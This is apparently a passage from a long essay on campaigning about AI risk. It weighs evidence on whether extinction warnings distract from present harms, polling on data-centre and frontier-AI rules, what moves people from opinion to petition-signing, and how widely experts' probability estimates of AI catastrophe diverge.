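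Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. Depending on their group, all five were about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not make AI seem less capable of causing present harms. That rating rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be chance after correcting for multiple tests. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause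 them.

One result did fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The study had 27 preregistered hypotheses, so one or two would be expected to pass the usual test by chance even if none of the effects were real. After the researchers corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A result that close to the limit doesn't rule out a distraction effect.

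The better reason to doubt the drop is that it did not replicate in the third study, where the rating rose by 0.11, well within chance. The published figures imply a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes the earlier drop but not a small one. The third study wasn't an exact repeat, though, because it had no British participants and each person rated every statement about present harms, rather than just one as in the second study. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result, but its text is about right in reporting no consistent evidence of distraction.

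The experiments also measured opinions right after people read five headlines. Someone who reads about extinction every week for two years might respond differently.

Some critics have changed their minds, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a sceptical response to the one-sentence statement. He has since said he was wrong to think that attention to extinction risk distracts from other AI risks. He reached that view before Hoes and Gilardi published, and applies it to the coalitions that influence policy as well as to individual opinion.

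### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

Survey experiments can't show how a legislature, a foundation or a newspaper divides its time and money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats that question as the part of the dispute that is still open, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

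Policy agendas certainly changed. Kayser-Bril notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but by late 2023 the President of the European Commission was talking about extinction. Bareis and colleagues argue that resources spent on one possible future "inevitably" come from another future or a present problem. They are right that the resources have to come from somewhere, but they needn't come from work on other AI problems.

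To tell whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, researchers have to count how much attention those harms receive, and not just their share of the talk about AI. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year, four of them on AI and all four about biased software. After a wave of extinction warnings, it holds eight on AI, four about bias and four about extinction, and drops four on farm subsidies. Bias has fallen from all of the AI hearings to half of them, but it still gets four hearings. If the committee had kept to four AI hearings and given two to extinction, bias would have had the same share but only two hearings.

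Extinction warnings show little sign of crowding out other AI risks in American state legislatures. Of the AI bills that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) sorts by subject, 2.9 percent concerned frontier or foundation models, the powerful general systems at the centre of extinction warnings, and 5.4 percent concerned AI safety. Government use of AI accounted for 14.6 percent, automated decisions and other high-risk uses for 11.7 percent, and employment for 9.6 percent. Bill counts can mislead, since one famous bill may take up more of a legislature's time than 50 obscure ones. California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks was famous, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and, in the same season, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

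Funders also continue to support work on present harms. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and Mozilla, committed $500 million over five years to address AI's effects on work, democracy, education and similar concerns, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. They might have given more without the extinction warnings, or less without the general alarm about AI.

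Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the distraction argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and judged it largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute. They cite continued legislation on present harms and an analysis that found steady or growing public interest in AI ethics. They also concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might prioritise cleaning AI training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider a waste of effort. They defend the emphasis on extinction at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, arguing that international meetings suit global risks, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution.

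The best recent evidence of neglect concerns discrimination. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, describes a near total collapse of broad state protections against discriminatory algorithms. Colorado, which had passed such a law in 2024, replaced it in May 2026 with one built around notice and disclosure. But talk of extinction is unlikely to have caused this. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026), from a group that lobbies for start-ups, attributes Colorado's retreat to legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the federal Justice Department joined. Meanwhile, state legislators turned to chatbots, data centres and consumer protection, so if any subject displaced discrimination, it was another present harm.

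### Whether the companies gain

In Scientific American in 2023, Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Others doubted that the executives warning of extinction were sincere. Narayanan and his co-authors argued that industry leaders who really expected AI to wipe everyone out should shut down their data centres at once. Executives can partly answer that their competitors would carry on, and their warnings could be true even if they were insincere.

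Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while extinction risk was in the news. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: ChatGPT made investors excited and other people worried at about the same time.

How a warning affects regulation depends on the remedy proposed with it. Companies that warn of extinction and offer voluntary rules look responsible while giving up little, as in Kayser-Bril's story about von der Leyen. That story is a poor explanation for her later retreat on the AI Act, since a politician who believed the warning would have had more reason to keep the Act strong. Binding rules aimed at catastrophe apply mainly to the largest developers, which have often resisted them. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills of this kind before endorsing an Illinois one in 2026.

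### Leading with jobs or children instead

Someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger from AI could still choose to talk mostly about jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend roughly this, based on their American ranking.

One argument for leading with present harms is that it would attract more people. A campaign limited to people who believe AI could cause extinction will stay small, and many people who consider extinction far-fetched are angry about chatbots or data centres. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by researchers who reject the usual extinction story, argues that work on present problems would unite more people and also help against long-term dangers.

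An alliance of child-safety groups and people worried about extinction helped persuade the Senate to reject a moratorium on state AI laws that Republican senators proposed in 2025. The moratorium would have blocked rules on both chatbots and catastrophic risks.

Supporters of the approach also argue that laws prompted by one harm come to cover others. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for years, and in 2022 a coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. The next year Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than self-harm. It requires platforms to deal with many kinds of illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, can enforce these duties. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the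 Act, but the government has kept strengthening it. In 2026, after the Grok scandal, it extended the rules to AI chatbots.

This is a good example of a sympathetic case helping a contested law survive. It is weaker evidence that one family's story produced the law, since the government had begun consulting on internet safety shortly before Molly died, and the bill was already in Parliament when the coroner gave his findings. The Act's scope widened from one kind of harmful content to others, and from social media to chatbots, but it does not require a company to show that it can control a system before building it. Britain's separate AI bill, meanwhile, stalled.

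The Act could widen because ministers can add offences and Ofcom can revise its codes without a new Act of Parliament. A law that only requires chatbots to carry a warning label would be much harder to widen. So campaigners who hope that a child-safety law will later cover greater dangers should care more about the regulator's powers than about how many votes the bill gets.

### The wrong remedy

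American states give a fair idea of what legislators do when children are the main concern. By July 2026 they had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, according to Brennen. Most of these laws build on earlier ones in California and New York, which require operators to say that the chatbot isn't human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Complying with these requirements would not necessarily keep an AI system under its makers' control.

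Over the same period, only Illinois was about to enact a full law on frontier models, with yearly outside audits. Connecticut put rules for chatbots and young people in the same act as a frontier provision, but that provision amounted to whistleblower protection. These cases suggest that concern about children doesn't lead to frontier rules by itself. They don't prove that chatbots crowded out frontier rules, which the Trump administration was also fighting.

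A focus on child safety can even help opponents of frontier rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws conflicting with his policy but spare those on child safety and data centres (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The administration's proposal the following March listed protecting children as its first objective and still sought to override state rules, according to the EDUCAUSE Review's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*. A parents' group that helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium would have much less reason to oppose this version, and people worried about extinction would lose an ally.

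A better test of the widening theory is under way in California, where legislators are considering a bill that would require companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before release. If it passes, inspectors and companies will get practice at pre-release testing, which rules for frontier AI would also need. Campaigners who lead with risks to children could push for measures like this instead of age checks, and would know fairly soon whether legislators agreed to extend them.

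### What campaigners owe their audience

Choosing which true thing to say first is not dishonest. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking might mention breathlessness before the risk of cancer, because the patient notices it on the stairs every day. But the doctor would be wrong to pretend to care about breathlessness, or to deny thinking about cancer if the patient asks.

A campaign that leads with one risk can misrepresent what its supporters agreed to. Suppose a mother signs a petition to make chatbots safer for children, and the organisers count her signature as support for halting the development of superintelligence. She might well agree with a halt, but nobody asked her. If the organisers stated in the petition that they also want a halt, and why, they could still lead with children and she could decide for herself.

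Campaigners who hide their main concern are also likely to be found out. Trippenbach and colleagues, to their credit, published their strategy, so any journalist can read it and other campaigners have little to gain from secrecy. *Nature*'s editors compared extinction talk to a magician's sleight of hand, and a company could try to discredit a child-safety campaign with the same comparison if the campaigners' real fear was extinction.

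It is hard to say how much trust a campaign would lose. Researchers could show two groups the same child-safety petition, tell one group that the organisers mainly fear extinction, and compare how many people in each sign and how many still trust the organisers a month later. They could also use Hoes and Gilardi's method to ask the reverse question, whether reading about harms to children makes people worry less about extinction.

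When experts stay silent about a risk, the public can also underestimate how many of them fear it, an effect that no single campaigner sees. People learn what experts fear partly by hearing experts say it. If 40 of 100 prominent researchers think extinction is a serious possibility, but all 40 talk only about jobs on television because audiences respond better to that topic, viewers will reasonably conclude that hardly any researcher is worried about extinction. Each researcher's choice is sensible for that evening's audience, but together these choices make the extinction warning harder to believe. The Center for AI Safety's statement was meant to break this kind of silence among researchers.

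Advocates have a stronger duty to be candid with legislators than with the public, because legislators choose the remedy. A witness who fears loss of control of AI but testifies only about chatbots encourages the committee to write a law about chatbots alone. Some campaigns speak plainly to lawmakers about extinction, and a number of those lawmakers have publicly supported them.

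## How the proposed remedy and the call to act change the response

A voter who accepts a warning about AI still has to decide whether to support the proposed remedy, and then whether to act herself. Both decisions depend heavily on how the question is framed.

### One ban, two levels of support

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked them three times about new data centres in their community, with a different pair of options each time.

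| Options offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban them, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban them, or allow them with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Allow them with AI safeguards, or with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

The institute described the ban in the same words both times. Support for it fell by 19 points because voters had a better alternative to compare it with, which could happen without any of them changing their opinion of data centres. Most likely, about 38 voters in 100 would rather have no data centre whatever the rules, and about 19 prefer a ban to an unregulated data centre but not to a regulated one. Strictly speaking, this isn't a framing effect, since a data centre with safeguards is a different policy from one without. But a campaigner who asks for a ban can't control what opponents will offer instead,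 so she needs to know how much support the ban has against each alternative.

In a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), the institute claimed majority support for the data centre with safeguards. That option had a majority only when the ban was not offered as an alternative. Against the ban, it led with 47 percent.

The voters were also choosing safeguards that no town could provide. These would apply to AI systems, and might include safety requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. A town council can refuse a data centre or limit its noise, but it can't write safety rules for the AI inside. The list also left out water and electricity. Some of the 38 percent who stuck with the ban may have objected to the building itself, which would fit Gallup's finding that Americans who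 oppose local data centres do so mostly for environmental reasons.

### What the format of a question does

In the institute's polling, support for a ban on more powerful AI shifted even more with the alternative offered. The proposed ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. They preferred the standards to no regulation by 78 to 8.

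All of these are forced choices between two positions. The format makes people weigh a proposal against an alternative, but the pollster chooses the alternative. Supporters of a ban could truthfully say that nearly two thirds of voters want one, and opponents that only a fifth do.

Respondents preferred standards to both alternatives in separate comparisons, so standards didn't win just by being the moderate option on a list. In the institute's earlier poll, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80 percent chose mandated standards from four approaches, which ranged from a pause to letting companies develop AI freely. This is weaker evidence because people often choose a middle option from such a list.

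Voters saw no counterargument in the question behind the 78 to 8 result, according to the wording in *AI Toplines* (2026), although the institute writes that it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". They read that mandatory standards would require companies to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control, but nothing about cost. They read that without regulation all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users, but not why anyone might want that. Some other questions included critics' arguments, such as the danger of slowing down American companies. On those, 59 percent supported national-security testing, 65 percent a formal review before release, and 71 percent compulsory safety tests.

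The institute includes these results in a set of eight wordings of a question about federal oversight, for which support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. But the eight differ in policy as well as wording, and the institute appears to have asked the whole sample all of them. To measure the effect of wording, it would have to describe the same policy in two ways, each to a random half of the sample.

Voters favoured oversight every time, by at least five to two, even after reading the case against it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found similar support in the summer of 2025. The 1,202 adults it surveyed were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities across party lines still favoured all five proposals it presented for domestic AI regulation.

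Support is higher when people only have to agree or disagree. In the institute's survey, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84 percent that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control, and 82 percent that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads, and the survey did not tell voters what an off switch would cost or what the alternatives were. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should act, so voters who accepted only one could not answer accurately.

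The 82 percent agreement matters most to anyone campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence, because the statement amounts to a conditional ban. Yet only 21 percent of the same voters preferred a conditional ban to mandatory standards. One ban starts at "smarter than humans" and the other at "more powerful than today's", but much of the 61-point gap probably arises because the statement didn't offer standards as an alternative. People who agree that nobody should build a dangerous thing until it is safe may have in mind something much closer to safety standards than to a halt.

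Other pollsters' figures vary in the same way. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. A month earlier, the institute had found 65 percent support for a formal review among voters who had just read arguments on both sides. The arguments may not explain the whole difference, because Verasight surveyed adults rather than likely voters and its question used the appealing word "independent".

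The question format can determine whether a proposal looks partisan. When the institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared AI safety standards, Republicans were in favour by 49 percent to 33, close to the Democrats' 55 to 28. A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May instead made people choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans chose to act independently. A Republican could consistently support shared standards and still prefer that the country act independently if it had to choose.

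### Weighing several features at once

Policy proposals have many parts, and voters may like some and dislike others. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to separate the effects of these parts. Researchers build imaginary proposals from randomly chosen features, show people two at a time and ask which they prefer. Because the features vary at random, the researchers can estimate how much each one raises a proposal's chance of being chosen.

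In a December 2025 survey, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States chose between hypothetical proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules.

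The experiment's 56 to 44 split is much narrower than the AI Policy Institute's 78 to 8, but the two numbers measure different things. The institute's result was a preference for rules over no rules, whereas every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, and even the less popular features drew ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The overall split also understates the preference between goals if the researchers gave each proposal its features independently. About half of the pairs would then have had the same goal in both proposals, so 56 to 44 overall would mean roughly 62 to 38 in the pairs where the goals differed.

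The contrast is clearest on who should be in charge. Voters polled by the institute preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62 percent to 24. In the conjoint experiment, the preference for government was about three points overall. It disappeared for AI in the workplace, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies. Americans did favour government, so the two studies agree on the direction of the preference. But a campaigner with room for a few sentences would do better to explain that a law is for safety than which agency would run it.

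Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals were short, listed no costs, and banned nothing. Their experiment can rank the features of regulation, but campaigners can't use it to estimate how many supporters a strict law would lose.

### Whether a warning needs a remedy

For *What the UK public thinks about AI*, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights played five recorded messages to a sample of about 2,800 British adults in December 2025, using data collected by YouGov. Listeners turned a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each message as it played, then rated it again afterwards. A score of 50 was neutral.

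One message began with worries about Britain's digital infrastructure. Between the 30th and 42nd seconds, the speaker proposed an independent regulator with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe AI systems. The researchers had sorted people into six groups by attitude, and scores rose by 11 to 18 points in every group. The gap between the most and least persuaded groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7, so the groups were closer on the solution than they had been on the problem.

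The steepest climb in any recording came during an accusation against companies that train AI on artists' work. The average rose 11.6 points in the eight seconds around the line "that's not progress; it's robbery". People also rated that message the most persuasive overall afterwards, at 75.4, ahead of the regulator message at 72.7 and a message about protecting workers at 72.2.

Of the five messages, one about preventing "runaway risks" was rated lowest while it played, both at the start (53.9) and at the end (66.1), although the speaker proposed keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now. That remedy was vague compared with a regulator that can switch things off. The message did better once people had thought about it, and overtook one about making Britain a leader in trusted AI, which had the highest opening rating but the lowest rating afterwards, at 67.1.

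The researchers conclude that a message works best when it has a named actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. That is plausible, and the part about blame fits what Ketelaars found among European protesters. But the five messages can't establish it, because they also differ in subject. The copyright message may have done best because people care about artists. To isolate the effect of the remedy, the researchers would have needed to test the warning about runaway AI with the regulator's powers added, or the regulator message with them taken out, and they did neither.

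In the focus groups, a participant called Freya dismissed the idea of losing control of AI because "you can just turn it off". Someone who thinks this could still agree that powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, because she assumes they already have one. So campaigners shouldn't read the American 86 percent as a count of people who accept the warning.

In the same survey, 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80 percent distrusted the British government's ability to control AI, which may keep people who want a remedy from asking for it. The researchers cite an analysis of more than 70 countries by Bauhr and Grimes, who found that exposing problems without offering a remedy or any recourse leads to resignation and lower political engagement. This suggests that a credible remedy should help move people to act as well as persuade them, but the British test measured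 only how persuasive people found each message.

### From wanting a law to signing for one

Concern about AI often does not lead to action. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Jain describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. The best experiment on moving people from opinion to action concerns jobs.

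*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, run in October and early November 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician. The optimist promised new jobs, higher productivity and policies to promote AI. The pessimist warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The third politician called the future uncertain and promised some support for AI and some protection for workers.

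Everyone then said whether policymakers should intervene and picked policies from a list. Next, the researchers offered three Change.org petitions, one for each outlook, and people could choose one or decline. The table shows the change from each speech, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Speech | Wants policymakers to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
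| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic speech increased support for intervention, which was already at 64 percent among people who read no speech. But it barely changed which interventions people wanted. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and training by similar small amounts.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is fair for two of the speeches. For the pessimistic one, the best estimate is a 0.8-point rise in willingness to sign, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. A campaigner can conclude that this warning did little to encourage people to sign, but not that warnings put people off.

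The design may explain part of this. Each speech had a diagnosis and a remedy, but no call to act. The politician promised to take care of the matter, which left readers nothing to do. The call to act came later, in the petitions, which people who had read no speech also saw.

Readers of the speeches also had to answer questions about them correctly before continuing, while the comparison group did not. Fatigue may therefore have reduced signatures for all three speeches. The drops were roughly twice as large among people who made few mistakes, which counts against fatigue because the task was least tedious for them. But careful readers may also be more selective about what they sign.

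The pessimistic speech did raise willingness to sign some petition among one group, people over 65, by 6.7 points. Older Americans also responded strongly to messages about jobs in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. However, Battiston and colleagues examined about a dozen groups, so a few would stand out by luck.

Across the whole survey, about 43 percent of people said they would sign a petition, but only 320, about 3 percent, did. The polling company had not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so people had to finish the survey, click through to another website and sign publicly. Supporters of the balanced petition were the most likely to follow through. The balanced petition received 52 percent of the signatures, against 36 percent for the pessimistic one and 12 percent for the optimistic one, even though slightly more people who read no speech had said they would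 sign the pessimistic petition than the balanced one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so it is unknown whether any speech affected who signed.

A gap this wide between promising to sign and signing should change what campaigners work on. If a campaign reaches 1,000 people like those in the survey, about 430 will promise to sign and 28 will do it. A better message that wins 35 more promises will add about two signatures if the new promisers follow through at the same rate. If the campaign instead raises the share of promisers who sign to one in ten, perhaps by showing them the form straight away, it will gain 15.

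The British trial by Social Change Lab supports this reasoning. More than a quarter of its participants signed a real petition, about nine times the rate in the three-country survey. That difference is far larger than the effect of any speech or argument in either study. The trials differed in date, country and subject as well as in how the researchers asked, so convenience can't be credited with all of it.

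Even the changes in opinion faded. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so participants had plenty of other news to think about, as most people would when they see a campaign message.

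### Urgency and efficacy: evidence from climate campaigns

Researchers have tested calls to act on climate change more thoroughly than calls to act on AI risk. The climate results are only suggestive for AI, because climate campaigners have an older movement behind them and can show pictures of damage that has already happened.

Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, ran a field trial with the British branch of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, showing Facebook advertisements for local climate talks to more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Each user saw either an exhortation to come or a polite request, with a picture of a protest, a diverse group of people or a climate impact such as flooding. Exhortations drew more clicks than requests and worked best with pictures of climate impacts. The effect was strongest in Birmingham and weakest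 in Cardiff.

People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite version, according to the London School of Economics' *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). This is a reason for caution about MaxDiff and every other method in which people judge messages, because they may be wrong about what will move them. Shreedhar's claim that "asking nicely backfires" goes further than the trial can support. The polite request did worse than the exhortation, but the trial compared only these two kinds of advertisement, so the polite one may still have done better than no advertisement.

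Clicking also takes little effort. Glessmer (2026) points out in a blog post on the trial that people may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm a prejudice, and that nobody knows how many went to the talks. If 14 in 15 people drop out between promising to sign and signing, a similar share could easily drop out between clicking and spending an evening at a talk.

In *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 people in the United States. The most consistently effective one combined collective efficacy, the belief that people can change things by acting together, with the emotional benefits of taking part. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, depending on the measure.

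This fits Benford's finding that alarm weakened the confidence of nuclear disarmament activists. But it doesn't contradict the Facebook result, because urgent wording needn't make people feel powerless when it comes with an invitation to a talk in their own city the following week. Every version of the advertisement gave a place and a date, so the trial compared ways of asking for something easy and definite. It doesn't show whether urging people to stop superintelligence would be as effective, since they would first have to work out what to do.

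An AI campaign that appealed to collective efficacy would need a true story of people succeeding together. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws is probably the best American example.

### The council chamber and the company's front door

Stop AI's members protest outside OpenAI's offices, whereas opponents of data centres usually go to council meetings. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its likely use of water and electricity. Stop AI's members believe that far more is at stake, but they have a much less clear idea than data centre opponents of what would count as winning.

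| | Local data-centre campaign | Protest to stop superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A council or planning board | Several companies, or several governments |
| When | The night of the vote | No set date |
| What counts as a win | Refusal, or conditions on the building | Every leading developer stops |

The factor in each row affects how much influence a resident thinks she has. If seven council members vote, she needs to persuade four, and she may have met one of them. Two hundred people in a hall will worry a town council but not the head of a company with hundreds of millions of users. The date gives her a reason to act this week. She also wins something even if every other town loses, whereas if only one company stopped building AI, it would mostly help its competitors.

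In the earlier arithmetic, motive is the stakes multiplied by the difference a person expects to make. She might put the data centre at 3 for stakes and 0.2 for expected difference, and superintelligence at 20 and 0.01. Her motive is then 0.6 for the council meeting and 0.2 for the protest, although she thinks superintelligence is nearly seven times as important.

The comparison has other explanations. Residents may be defending their house prices and electricity bills, which many people will do without thinking about how much influence they have. They may already know one another from school or church. Refusal also hurts a company that can look elsewhere, so a council gives up less by refusing than a government would by halting an industry. To separate these explanations from the effect of a specific call to act, researchers could randomly assign sympathisers to receive one of two appeals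 about the same AI bill, only one of which gives the committee chair's name and the hearing date, and count the calls from each group.

The local campaigns have their own weakness as a way to reduce AI's dangers. After the Tucson vote, the developer of Project Blue kept pursuing it outside the city. Keeping a data centre out of a town may protect the town's water, but the company can train the same AI system elsewhere, under whatever rules apply there.

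People who want safety rules for AI can still have the advantages of a council meeting once a bill reaches a committee, which has members, a timetable and amendments that a campaign might win. Opponents of the Senate moratorium had a vote to campaign on because its supporters had brought it forward. Campaigners who want a new law first have to find a legislator willing to get it scheduled.

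## Why probabilities of harm are hard to frame

A town council votes on a data centre on a known date, and afterwards everyone can see who won. Warnings about losing control of AI rarely offer anything so definite. They often come as estimates, such as a 5 percent chance of extinction, or a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe this century if AI improves quickly. There is an argument that campaigners can't frame claims like these without spoiling them:

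- A strong frame needs a definite event, someone to blame and a remedy.
- A technical risk claim describes a range of outcomes under stated conditions.
- When an event has never happened, nobody can check its probability against past cases, and experts' estimates differ widely.
- Audiences handle claims of this kind poorly.
- So a campaigner who keeps the conditions and the uncertainty loses the audience, and one who drops them misstates the risk.

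The demand for a culprit is consistent with what Ketelaars found among European protesters. But the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement attracted hundreds of signatures without naming a culprit or a remedy, so naming them probably matters less for winning agreement than for writing a law.

### How far the estimates diverge

The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The survey's leader ran it again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results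 as "coming soon" in 2025.

In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. About a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. A voter who asks a chatbot could be told "about 10 percent" without learning that researchers' answers range from 0 to 70 percent. But Kauk required a single best estimate and a range, so a chatbot might describe more of the disagreement in an ordinary conversation.

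Surveys of small or self-selected groups give other figures. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 percent or more. At a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer before the talks was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may also have affected the answers.

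Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 46 percent to 99.9 percent by people well known for working on the problem, and notes that many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) records in its notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the probability of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

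Discussion doesn't necessarily bring people's estimates of risk closer together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, debated in teams for prize money. The experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent, according to the results announced in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The organisers had hoped the two groups' estimates would converge, but they mostly didn't, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

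### One figure, several claims

The figure of 10 percent recurs in discussions of AI risk, sometimes as a probability and sometimes as a death toll, so the repetition could be mistaken for agreement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers.

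| Who gave the estimate | Figure | Event | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | None stated |
| Expert panel | 10% | More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | AI progress is rapid |
| Same panel | 2% | Same | 2100 | AI progress is slow |
| 272 experts | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | No new AI safeguards |
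| 241 language models | 10% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | None |

A catastrophe as the panel defined it could leave more than seven billion people alive. The 272 experts would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody as catastrophic. A campaigner who says that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent could cite any of these people, and many listeners will picture extinction. The panel's answers also depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. Its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress was slow and 1 percent if it was rapid.

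Such details soon drop out of public statements. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence being built with current methods. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Scher gave the median view of surveyed researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The median answer to the survey's general question was 5 percent, and that question covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, as well as extinction. Scher may have had another question in mind, since the survey asked about extinction in several ways.

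### Nothing to count

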